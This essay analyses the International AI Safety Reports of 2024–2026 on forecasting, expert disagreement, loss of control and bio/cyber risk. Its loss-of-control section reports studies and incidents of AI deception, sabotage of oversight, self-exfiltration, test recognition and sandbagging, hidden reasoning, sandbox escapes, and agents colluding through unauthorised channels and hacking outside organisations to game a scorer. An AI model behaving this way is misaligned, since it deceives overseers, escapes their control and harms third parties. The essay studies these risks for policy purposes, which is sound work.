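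Openness about dissent has a drawback, though. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* presented the interim report mainly as news that experts disagreed, and a government looking for a reason to wait could easily use such a headline. But the experts did disagree, and anyone who followed the field would have noticed if the writers had hidden this.

A better objection is that "some experts" could mean 5% of them or 50%. Suppose that a share *p* of experts put the chance of some outcome at 90% and everyone else puts it at 10%. The average estimate is then

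average = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

If 5% of the experts are in the first group, the average is 14%. If half of them are, it is 50%, and if 95% are, it is 86%. The sentence "Some experts think this very likely, while others think it very unlikely" is true in all three cases, though a policymaker might reasonably act differently in each.

The phrase "some experts" also doesn't specify a field, whereas "many economists" does. The experts might be people who build AI models, people who study weapons, or philosophers, and the balance of opinion could differ between these groups.

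Dividing experts into "some" and "others" also gives the two groups equal weight and can suggest a conflict where there may be none. In the interim report, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". A person could hold the first view and still consider rapid progress possible. The second group combines people who only consider rapid progress possible with people who expect it.

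The writers could reply that they usually have no numbers to give. Existing surveys of experts cover only some of these questions, and an invented percentage would be worse than a vague word. A headcount can also overstate the evidence, because a hundred researchers who have all read the same three papers did not reach their views independently.

This is a fair reason not to give exact figures, but a phrase like "a small minority" or "roughly half" would rule out most of the possibilities. People who know a field well enough to write its main international assessment can often tell a fringe view from a common one. Where they can't, they could say so, because readers should know when nobody has any idea how opinion divides.

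*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between synthesising evidence and forming a consensus. Bommasani has been in the writing group for all three editions of the AI reports, which synthesise evidence and can identify a consensus that already exists. At the IPCC, groups of authors meet repeatedly and argue until they reach a reasoned agreement, without voting. Where they fail, they use calibrated terms to show the uncertainty. Bommasani knew of no established body that did this for AI policy, though he was writing before the UN panel existed.

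He would not give the job to Bengio's team, because the report already takes over a hundred people many months. He proposes NeurIPS, an AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He acknowledges that the AI industry helps fund the conference and is well represented in its leadership. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest could deal with this, but companies have far more at stake in AI policy than in the review of a single paper.

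If Bommasani is right, "some experts" often accurately reflects how little the writers know about their colleagues' opinions. The 2026 report uses such phrases less but has no replacement for them. Its summary still attributes views on jobs to "some" economists and "others", without indicating how many are on each side.

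## How fast AI will advance

Many of the risks in the reports depend on AI becoming more capable, so governments need to know how soon that might happen. All three editions have a section on this, but none could narrow the answer much.

In 2024 Bengio wrote that different experts supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. In 2025 he wrote that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supported each possibility. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress by 2030 could plausibly plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. They found "little expert consensus" on which was most likely, although most experts expected at least some improvement.

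The range did not narrow in two years, and it widened at the lower end, from slow progress to a plateau. But the three passages are about different years, and experts can remain equally unsure about the years ahead even after they know how earlier years turned out.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that developments since January 2025 had largely been consistent with the rapid trajectories described in the previous edition. This is the closest the series has come to checking one of its own forecasts, but the test was easy to pass because the 2025 wording allowed for any speed of progress. Some experts had made a riskier forecast in 2024, when they thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. Nobody defined "slowdown", but the test results in the later editions showed no sign of one.

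### Is scaling enough?

The experts disagree mainly about scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power (compute). By the time of the interim report, developers had been increasing the compute used to train leading models about fourfold a year and the data about 2.5-fold. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate these inputs to how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A tenfold increase in compute, for example, tends to improve performance by a predictable amount.

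Some researchers conclude that much more compute, perhaps with a few modest new ideas, could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Others think that deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, lacks abilities that scaling can't provide, such as common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, or the ability to generalise from a few examples. They expect further progress to need breakthroughs, which are rare. Even after a breakthrough, progress might take years, because developers have built their tools and data centres around the current methods.

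Scaling laws can't settle how fast AI will advance, because they are patterns in past results and might break down at larger scales. They also predict overall performance, not particular skills such as adding large numbers, which models became able to do quite suddenly once researchers prompted them to work step by step.

The two camps also disagree about whether past progress reflects a growing ability to reason or memorised patterns, and both can cite experiments. In the 2025 report, Bengio cited a study in which adding irrelevant sentences to primary-school maths problems reduced the accuracy of an early version of OpenAI's o1 model by 17.5%. But he also cited models that had solved reasoning problems whose solutions were not in their training data.

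Even if scaling works, developers could run short of something they need for it:

- **Data.** Developers may use up the text on the public internet by about 2030. They can turn to images and video, or to text written by AI, though AI-written text has worked best in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers.
- **Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build.
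- **Electricity.** The 2025 report put the needs of the largest training runs in 2030 at 1 to 5 gigawatts, and the 2026 report raised this to 4 to 16.
- **Money.** The compute for a leading model cost about $500 million in 2025, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Investors could decide that the returns don't justify it.
- **Time.** Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027.

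The series did become more definite about these bottlenecks. In 2024 Bengio described an ongoing debate about whether and for how long developers could keep scaling rapidly. In 2025 he judged that they probably could until about 2030, and probably not for long afterwards. The 2026 report also called rapid scaling technically feasible until around 2030. But both later editions seem to rely heavily on the same 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, so the 2026 passage is weak evidence that more experts came to share the 2025 judgment.

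### A second kind of scaling

The debate changed in late 2024 because developers found another use for compute. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correctly solving problems with known answers. The models learned to write out a long "chain of thought", breaking a problem into steps before answering. Giving them more compute to work on each question improved their results further. This is called inference scaling, because "inference" is the stage at which a trained model responds to users.

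In the 2025 report, Bengio described it as a potentially more effective approach that might take over if larger models brought diminishing returns. It didn't show which camp had been right, because it could be taken as another success for more compute or as evidence that progress had needed a new idea. Bengio had already suggested in the interim report that the two views might be compatible, and mentioned that many researchers were trying to improve models' slow, deliberate reasoning.

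Later evidence suggests that making models larger was no longer enough by itself. According to the 2026 report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, but the company discontinued it. Its successor, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train and scored higher on a range of tests. A forecaster might therefore have been right to expect diminishing returns from larger models but wrong about how fast AI would advance.

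The strongest early evidence for inference scaling was the o3 results, which OpenAI released after the writers had finished the 2025 text. In the Chair's note, Bengio called the results evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", but he added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would do on open-ended, real-world tasks. He also pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that researchers were bringing down the cost of the new method. The report's sentence about progress being "anything from slow to extremely rapid" has a footnote pointing to this note. Readers therefore get a range that favours no speed, along with a hint from the Chair that the faster end had become more likely.

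The first Key Update, published in October 2025, covered nine more months of evidence. Bengio and colleagues attributed many of the biggest gains to reinforcement learning and inference scaling, although the four largest training runs to date were also for models released that year. The best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score had risen from almost zero at the start of 2024 to over 60%.

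The progress was real, but the headline scores probably exaggerated it, since some of that second gain may have come from memorization. One analysis found that models' output overlapped word for word with up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. On a programming test designed to avoid memorization, the top model without tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

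*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the report's leaders, says that reasoning models went from a recent development to "background infrastructure" within the year.

### Four scenarios and a few probabilities

For the 2026 report, the OECD drew up four scenarios for 2030 and judged all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
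|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants with broad knowledge and some ability to use computers | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many professional tasks lasting a month | Moore's law |
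| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, like human-level remote workers | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

This is more useful than "slow" or "extremely rapid", because a reader in 2030 can check which description best fits the AI of the day. The fit may be imperfect, since each scenario combines several abilities. For example, an AI system might complete month-long programming projects and still be unable to learn on the job. The scenarios also have no probabilities, so a minister can't tell whether the writers thought a stall had a 2% or a 40% chance.

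The forecasts in the same chapter do have probabilities. Bengio and colleagues took several of them from the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of the US electricity supply by the end of 2030.

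Another set of forecasts was about whether AI could speed up AI research. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that progress as large as that of 2018 to 2024 would happen in just two years, a threefold acceleration. The median was 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events. The estimate (apparently that of the superforecasters) rose to 18% assuming AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The figures seem to come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

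These were not the first numbers in the series that anyone could check. The interim report already included dated projections, such as AI using at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2026. But these were mostly extrapolations, without a statement of how likely they were to come true. The 2026 forecasts appear to be the first that attach a probability to a dated outcome, which makes it possible to score the people who made them. A common method is

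score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the threefold acceleration happens, the specialists will score 0.64 and the superforecasters about 0.85. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and about 0.006. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the method can't tell us much about the FrontierMath predictions, though it is still possible to see whether they were too slow.

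GPT-5 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath when the 2026 report was written. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the revised benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that can do this can almost certainly solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems, which the experts had not expected until about 2030.

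The acceleration forecast is still open. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling is short of threefold, and the study concerns one company, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look rather low.

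All these forecasts came from survey respondents. Bengio's team reported them without endorsing them, so inaccurate forecasts would not show that the team had misjudged anything.

### Checking the compute projection

In 2024 Bengio wrote that, if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times the training compute of the largest models published in 2023 by the end of 2026, which is now less than a month away. In 2025 he put the figure at roughly 100 times.

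The interim report lists Inflection-2 as the largest 2023 model with a publicly reported compute figure, at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic in a training run. The 2024 projection therefore meant a model trained with between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of key findings lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 50 times the figure for Inflection-2. On this baseline, the projection came true more than a year early, because Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

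The 2025 projection is harder to check because Bengio measures it in one passage against GPT-4, and OpenAI has never published that model's training compute. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Inflection-2, for example, Grok 4 would have taken only 25 times as much as GPT-4. No publicly known model has reached 100 times either baseline.

A model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the compute used for Inflection-2, may well exist without appearing in Epoch AI's summary. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer should have passed 10²⁷ FLOP within months of Grok 4. Developers often keep these figures secret, and the summary may be out of date. But developers may also have put more of their compute into inference and less into ever larger training runs, in which case growth in training compute did slow.

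Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but the estimates can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores. Checking this projection depends on what a handful of companies choose to publish, while climate scientists can check a projection of warming against thermometer readings.

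The next projection will be even harder to check because the 2026 report gives two versions of it. A summary box projects 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030, while the main text projects roughly 3,000-fold growth if the current trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, compute would grow 125-fold in three years (5³) and about 3,000-fold in five (5⁵ = 3,125). The report doesn't explain the difference.

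### From half an hour to a working week

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably (80% of the time) complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. At a 50% success rate, the tasks could be ones that take a programmer about two and a half hours.

The figures come from METR, which gave models about 170 software and research tasks and rated each task by how long it takes a human expert. METR then worked out each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Fox, who helped write the last two editions of the report, describes the resulting chart as a key reference for the series in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

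The 2026 writers reported that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If that continued,

time horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/7)

and half an hour would become four hours after 21 months and a 40-hour working week after about 44. The report accordingly expects tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

The 50% figure was already out of date when the report was published. A month earlier, on 3 January 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes, nearly twice the report's figure. The same thing had happened with o3 a year before, but this time the report had no Chair's note.

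Specialists also underestimated AI progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already thought her prediction was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time a person would need for them.

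METR then added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

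It is probably fairer to compare this one-week figure with two and a half hours than with the half hour in the 2026 report, because the half hour was for an 80% success rate and METR's headline figures are usually for 50%. That makes the increase 16-fold, or four doublings. Four doublings would have taken 28 months at the report's rate, but they took a little over a year, so on tasks of this kind AI advanced about twice as fast as the trend in the report.

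But equal multiples on METR's scale don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. One of the 2026 report's headline findings, that agents had gone from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, falls in this easy range and so probably overstates progress in 2025. The rise from two and a half hours to a week doesn't have this problem.

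METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the 2025 and 2026 reports, as saying he isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

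The gap also appears in data from AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts. The benchmark horizons are estimates, not METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios may be off, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

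The 2026 report had warned that METR's tasks might overstate progress because they lack the "messy" features of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. That warning has held up better than the report's seven-month trend.

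## Loss of control over AI systems

An AI agent that can work alone for a week is harder to supervise than one that stops after an hour. Faster progress therefore makes it more urgent to understand loss of control, in which nobody can rein in an AI system. Each of the three editions assesses whether the AI systems of its time could cause this and describes how likely experts think it is in the future.

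| Passage | Can current systems cause it? | How likely is it in the future? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, summary | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might occur and how hard it would be to mitigate |
| 2024, section 4.2.3 | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe |
| 2025, summary | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe |
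| 2025, section 2.2.3 | "Experts agree" that they pose no meaningful risk | The same three views |
| 2026, summary | They lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | No range of opinion |
| 2026, section 2.2.2 | "Early signs" of the capabilities, but not at a sufficient level | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |

In 2024 Bengio reported a consensus among experts that current AI systems did not pose a risk of loss of control. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote, without attributing the judgment to experts, that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Writers commit themselves to more when they state a claim directly than when they report what experts think. The IPCC used stronger language in this sense in 2021, when it called human-caused warming "unequivocal".

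Here, though, the change is probably only stylistic. Bengio's 2025 chapter already included "Existing AI systems are not capable of undermining human control", right before its sentence about expert agreement. The 2026 report also dropped the word "consensus" throughout its summary.

Climate researchers kept finding more support for the statement attributing warming to human activity, but AI systems kept getting closer to the capabilities they were said to lack. In 2024 Bengio wrote that the risk from known systems appeared "negligible". The 2026 wording, that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", is a little weaker.

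Each report's claim about what current systems can do would be new even if the wording had stayed the same, because "current systems" meant GPT-4 and Claude 3 in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2026. The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024 it included cases in which people hand over decisions to AI under economic pressure until society can no longer constrain it. The 2026 chapter covers only AI systems that actively undermine control, and only cases in which regaining it would be "extremely costly or impossible". Being sure that current systems can't cause loss of control is easier when the term covers only outcomes this severe.

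### From three camps to two

The 2024 summary mentions only that experts disagreed, but the corresponding chapter divides them into three camps. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. In 2025 Bengio moved the three camps into the summary, changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood", and applied the estimates to "the next several years".

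A modest chance within several years is more worrying than a low chance at some unspecified time. The interim report's writers had all stayed on, so the change from "low" to "modest" was probably deliberate. But Bengio gave no survey figures, so readers can't tell whether anyone had raised their estimate or the writers had just chosen a better word.

The 2026 chapter divides experts into only two camps: those who find loss of control implausible, and those who think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be. Someone who expects it to happen is now in the same group as someone who gives it a 2% chance. This grouping doesn't mean that the most worried experts changed their minds. Bengio and colleagues wrote that opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", exactly as in 2025.

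The 2026 summary omits all of this, so a minister who reads only the summary will learn that current systems can't cause loss of control and are improving, but not that experts are deeply divided about what happens next.

### Why the camps disagree

According to the 2026 chapter, three things have to come together. AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, they need a tendency to use them that way, and people have to deploy them where they have the opportunity. The probability of loss of control is then

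P(loss of control) = P(capabilities) × P(use, given capabilities) × P(opportunity, given both)

Suppose one expert puts these three conditions at 90%, 50% and 80%, and another puts them at 20%, 10% and 30%. Multiplying gives 36% for the first expert and 0.6% for the second. The results differ by a factor of 60, though the experts differ by at most a factor of five on any condition. A sceptic can also fully accept two conditions and still reject the conclusion by doubting the third.

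In 2025 Bengio listed ten capabilities that researchers had proposed as relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, hacking and a system's ability to copy itself. The 2026 list has seven and omits hacking, although the chapter still mentions that a system could use offensive capabilities to prevent people from regaining control.

Nobody knows which combination of capabilities would be enough for an AI system to escape human control. The answer also depends on the safeguards around the system, since better oversight takes more ability to evade. The claim that AI systems "lack the capabilities" therefore doesn't refer to an established threshold.

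Some of the disagreement about capabilities is about how fast AI will progress. Bengio wrote in 2025 that if progress was extremely rapid, it was impossible to rule out AI becoming capable enough for loss of control within several years, but he thought this unlikely if progress was slower.

Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control. Bengio quotes one of the founders of modern machine learning as arguing that "we should not resist succession" by AI. But most of the concern is about misalignment, a tendency of AI systems to act against the intentions of their developers or users.

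One cause of misalignment is that developers reward the wrong thing. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write increasingly convincing but false summaries, often with invented quotations that the raters took for real.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. More dangerously, a system that can tell when people are watching could learn to behave well only then. Bengio compares it to a dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, so it learns to stay off only while the owner is at home.

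There is also a mathematical argument. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so in models of idealised agents that plan well enough, most goals lead the agent to resist shutdown. This applies even to an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee, because "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". However, most of these models assume that training produces a goal at random, but developers have a lot of influence over it. The 2026 chapter omits the mathematics and relies on experiments.

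Some sceptics think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. They can point out that training with human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive outputs, and that AI systems usually draw fewer wrong lessons when they learn from more varied examples. In 2025 Bengio found little evidence that mistakes like the one with the coin were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. Even an irreversible loss of control might not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing.

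An AI agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot doesn't. Companies can limit this access, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that competition may push them to spend less on doing so.

### Evidence from tests

The evidence in 2024 was limited. Chatbots adjusted their stated opinions to match their users', and in a few case studies AI systems learned to create false beliefs in others because this helped them reach a goal. Bengio thought such findings only weakly supported the mathematical argument.

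By the 2025 report, OpenAI had tested its o1 model, or paid others to test it, for all ten capabilities on the list before releasing it. One outside research organisation found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means achieving goals by evading oversight. Bengio called the overall advance since the interim report modest.

The 2026 chapter has more examples of models behaving in these ways. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. One model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. The instruction makes these results poor evidence about ordinary use, but they do show that the models could do these things.

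Models were less capable of surviving on their own. They did well at some tasks needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, but could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. The chart illustrating this covers GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were no longer leading models when the report came out.

The most important new evidence was that models could often tell a test from real use. In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of those capabilities. In its written reasoning, o3 said that this might be a test of its alignment and considered doing badly on purpose. In another experiment, researchers gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete, and it again wrote that this might be a test. In some experiments, models scored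 lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment.

Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model behaves well in a test 99% of the time and an unsafe model only 10% of the time. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by about 10 (0.99 ÷ 0.10). But if the unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well 90% of the time, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90).

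Test recognition also casts doubt on the judgment about current systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states flatly that these systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, then immediately warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models can recognise tests and find loopholes in them. The report should therefore have stated its judgment with less confidence.

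Models also sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in tests described in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings.

### The agents that got out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had carried out the attack. The company had removed its models' safeguards and was testing their hacking skills in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face without being told to, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains.

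OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents were trying to pass a test, but many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope but joined in anyway.

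OpenAI had already tried to stop this kind of cooperation. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 4 July they caused a service outage by changing one of the company's systems. OpenAI revoked their access and removed the message channel, but a few days later the agents had found a way to build another, as the Center for AI Safety reported in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. If so, this is a real case of developers rewarding the wrong thing.

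Other organisations found similar incidents. Anthropic checked its records and found that several Claude models had broken into three outside organisations; the first break-in was in April. Meta also found cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The damage from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents appears to have been limited.

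The incident did not meet the 2026 definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The agents existed only as long as their test runs lasted, and Wijk and colleagues saw activity drop as many of those runs ended. To meet the definition, the agents would have had to keep themselves running somewhere else. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. That is true in the everyday sense, since the company took several days to realise that they were on the internet.

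### Bengio at the Security Council

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio said that AI agents had "acted in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". He called the dangers "real and imminent" but acknowledged that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He asked for licences and liability insurance for the most advanced AI, and for developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy.

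Bengio could not have written this in the series, which makes no policy recommendations. Its tone is also much more alarmed than that of the February report, according to which current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because "imminent" may refer to misuse and the concentration of power, which Bengio also warned the Council about. The speech shows how worried the Chair is, but not how many experts agree with him. Since he has the final say on the wording, the next edition will probably sound less calm, and readers will need to know whether that is because of the evidence or his own views.

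### Could the sentence stand?

Agents that escape are less dangerous if people can see what they are doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that oversight matters all the more because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. In May 2026 the institute warned, in a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts, that this oversight was likely to erode without effective intervention. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

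Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to monitor it, but this works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The details are in the report by 凤凰网.

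The researchers also asked models to escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version tested was a pre-release model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

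Given this evidence, the International AI Safety Report could probably still defend the words "lack the capabilities", because no AI system is known to have stayed out of control after people tried to stop it. But it could not repeat the reasons it gave in February. The 2026 chapter describes the relevant capabilities as rudimentary, limited to laboratory settings, and usually accompanied by basic failures or quick detection. It also states that systems at the time could not use several of them together over long periods in the real world. In July, OpenAI's agents combined planning, hacking and concealment for days against a real company.

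A sceptic would answer that these incidents came from flawed tests. OpenAI had removed the safeguards and set impossible tasks, and the agents were trying to pass the tests rather than gain power. Similarly, in a UK AI Security Institute test that was impossible by mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Such incidents might become rare with better tests and tighter security. The sceptic could add that OpenAI regained control of its agents, and that little damage has so far followed months of warnings about escaped AI.

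The last point is the sceptic's best one because it bears directly on the definition. The agents' modest motive is less reassuring, since the argument about the coffee was only that AI systems would get around people who stood between them and an ordinary goal, not that they would want power for its own sake. It is also worrying that OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents failed and that the company then took days to notice that they were on the internet, since it couldn't regain control until it knew it had lost it.

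The next edition would be more accurate if it replaced "lack the capabilities" with two separate judgments. The first is that AI agents can already escape from test environments and act against their developers' intentions for days. The second is that no agent has yet shown it can keep operating once people try to shut it down. Readers could then check each judgment against the following year's evidence. Checking the second would require new tests of self-replication on the latest models.

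## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The reports' wording on biological weapons and cyberattacks changed a great deal from 2024 to 2026, while their judgment that current AI systems could not cause loss of control stayed much the same. The May 2024 report found "no strong evidence" that AI systems posed a biological weapons risk, and no "substantial evidence" that they could automate sophisticated hacking tasks. By the 2026 report, several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were also using AI in real cyberattacks.

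### Three judgments on biological weapons

| Edition | Judgment | Whose judgment | Who might get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | There is "no strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | The writers' | Malicious actors in general |
| 2025 | The risk from one company's best model is "medium", up from "low" | OpenAI's | Experts |
| 2026 | Tests cannot exclude meaningful help | Several AI companies' | Novices |

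The 2024 judgment rested on very little research. A few teams had run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. Bengio called the results mixed. The studies looked at finding information, and none had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. He left chemical weapons out of the assessment because there was too little research on them.

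By the time of the 2025 report, OpenAI had compared plans written by its o1 model with plans by people with a relevant PhD, and evaluators rated o1's as better 72% of the time. The evaluators could not find some of the details in o1's plans online. They preferred o1's laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4. On one set of weapons-related questions, o1 got 80% right, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its risk rating to "medium". Bengio pointed out that OpenAI did not test whether o1 would help novices.

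These are large improvements in documents, but an evaluator who prefers one plan to another hasn't shown that either would work. Evaluators may prefer a clear, complete text partly for its presentation. The instructions also left out crucial safety details, so someone who followed them could have had a serious accident.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe how three companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" and turned on the matching safeguards for the first time, which it called a "precautionary approach" because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not shown that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would. Google DeepMind added protections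 to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

### Missing evidence of danger and missing evidence of safety

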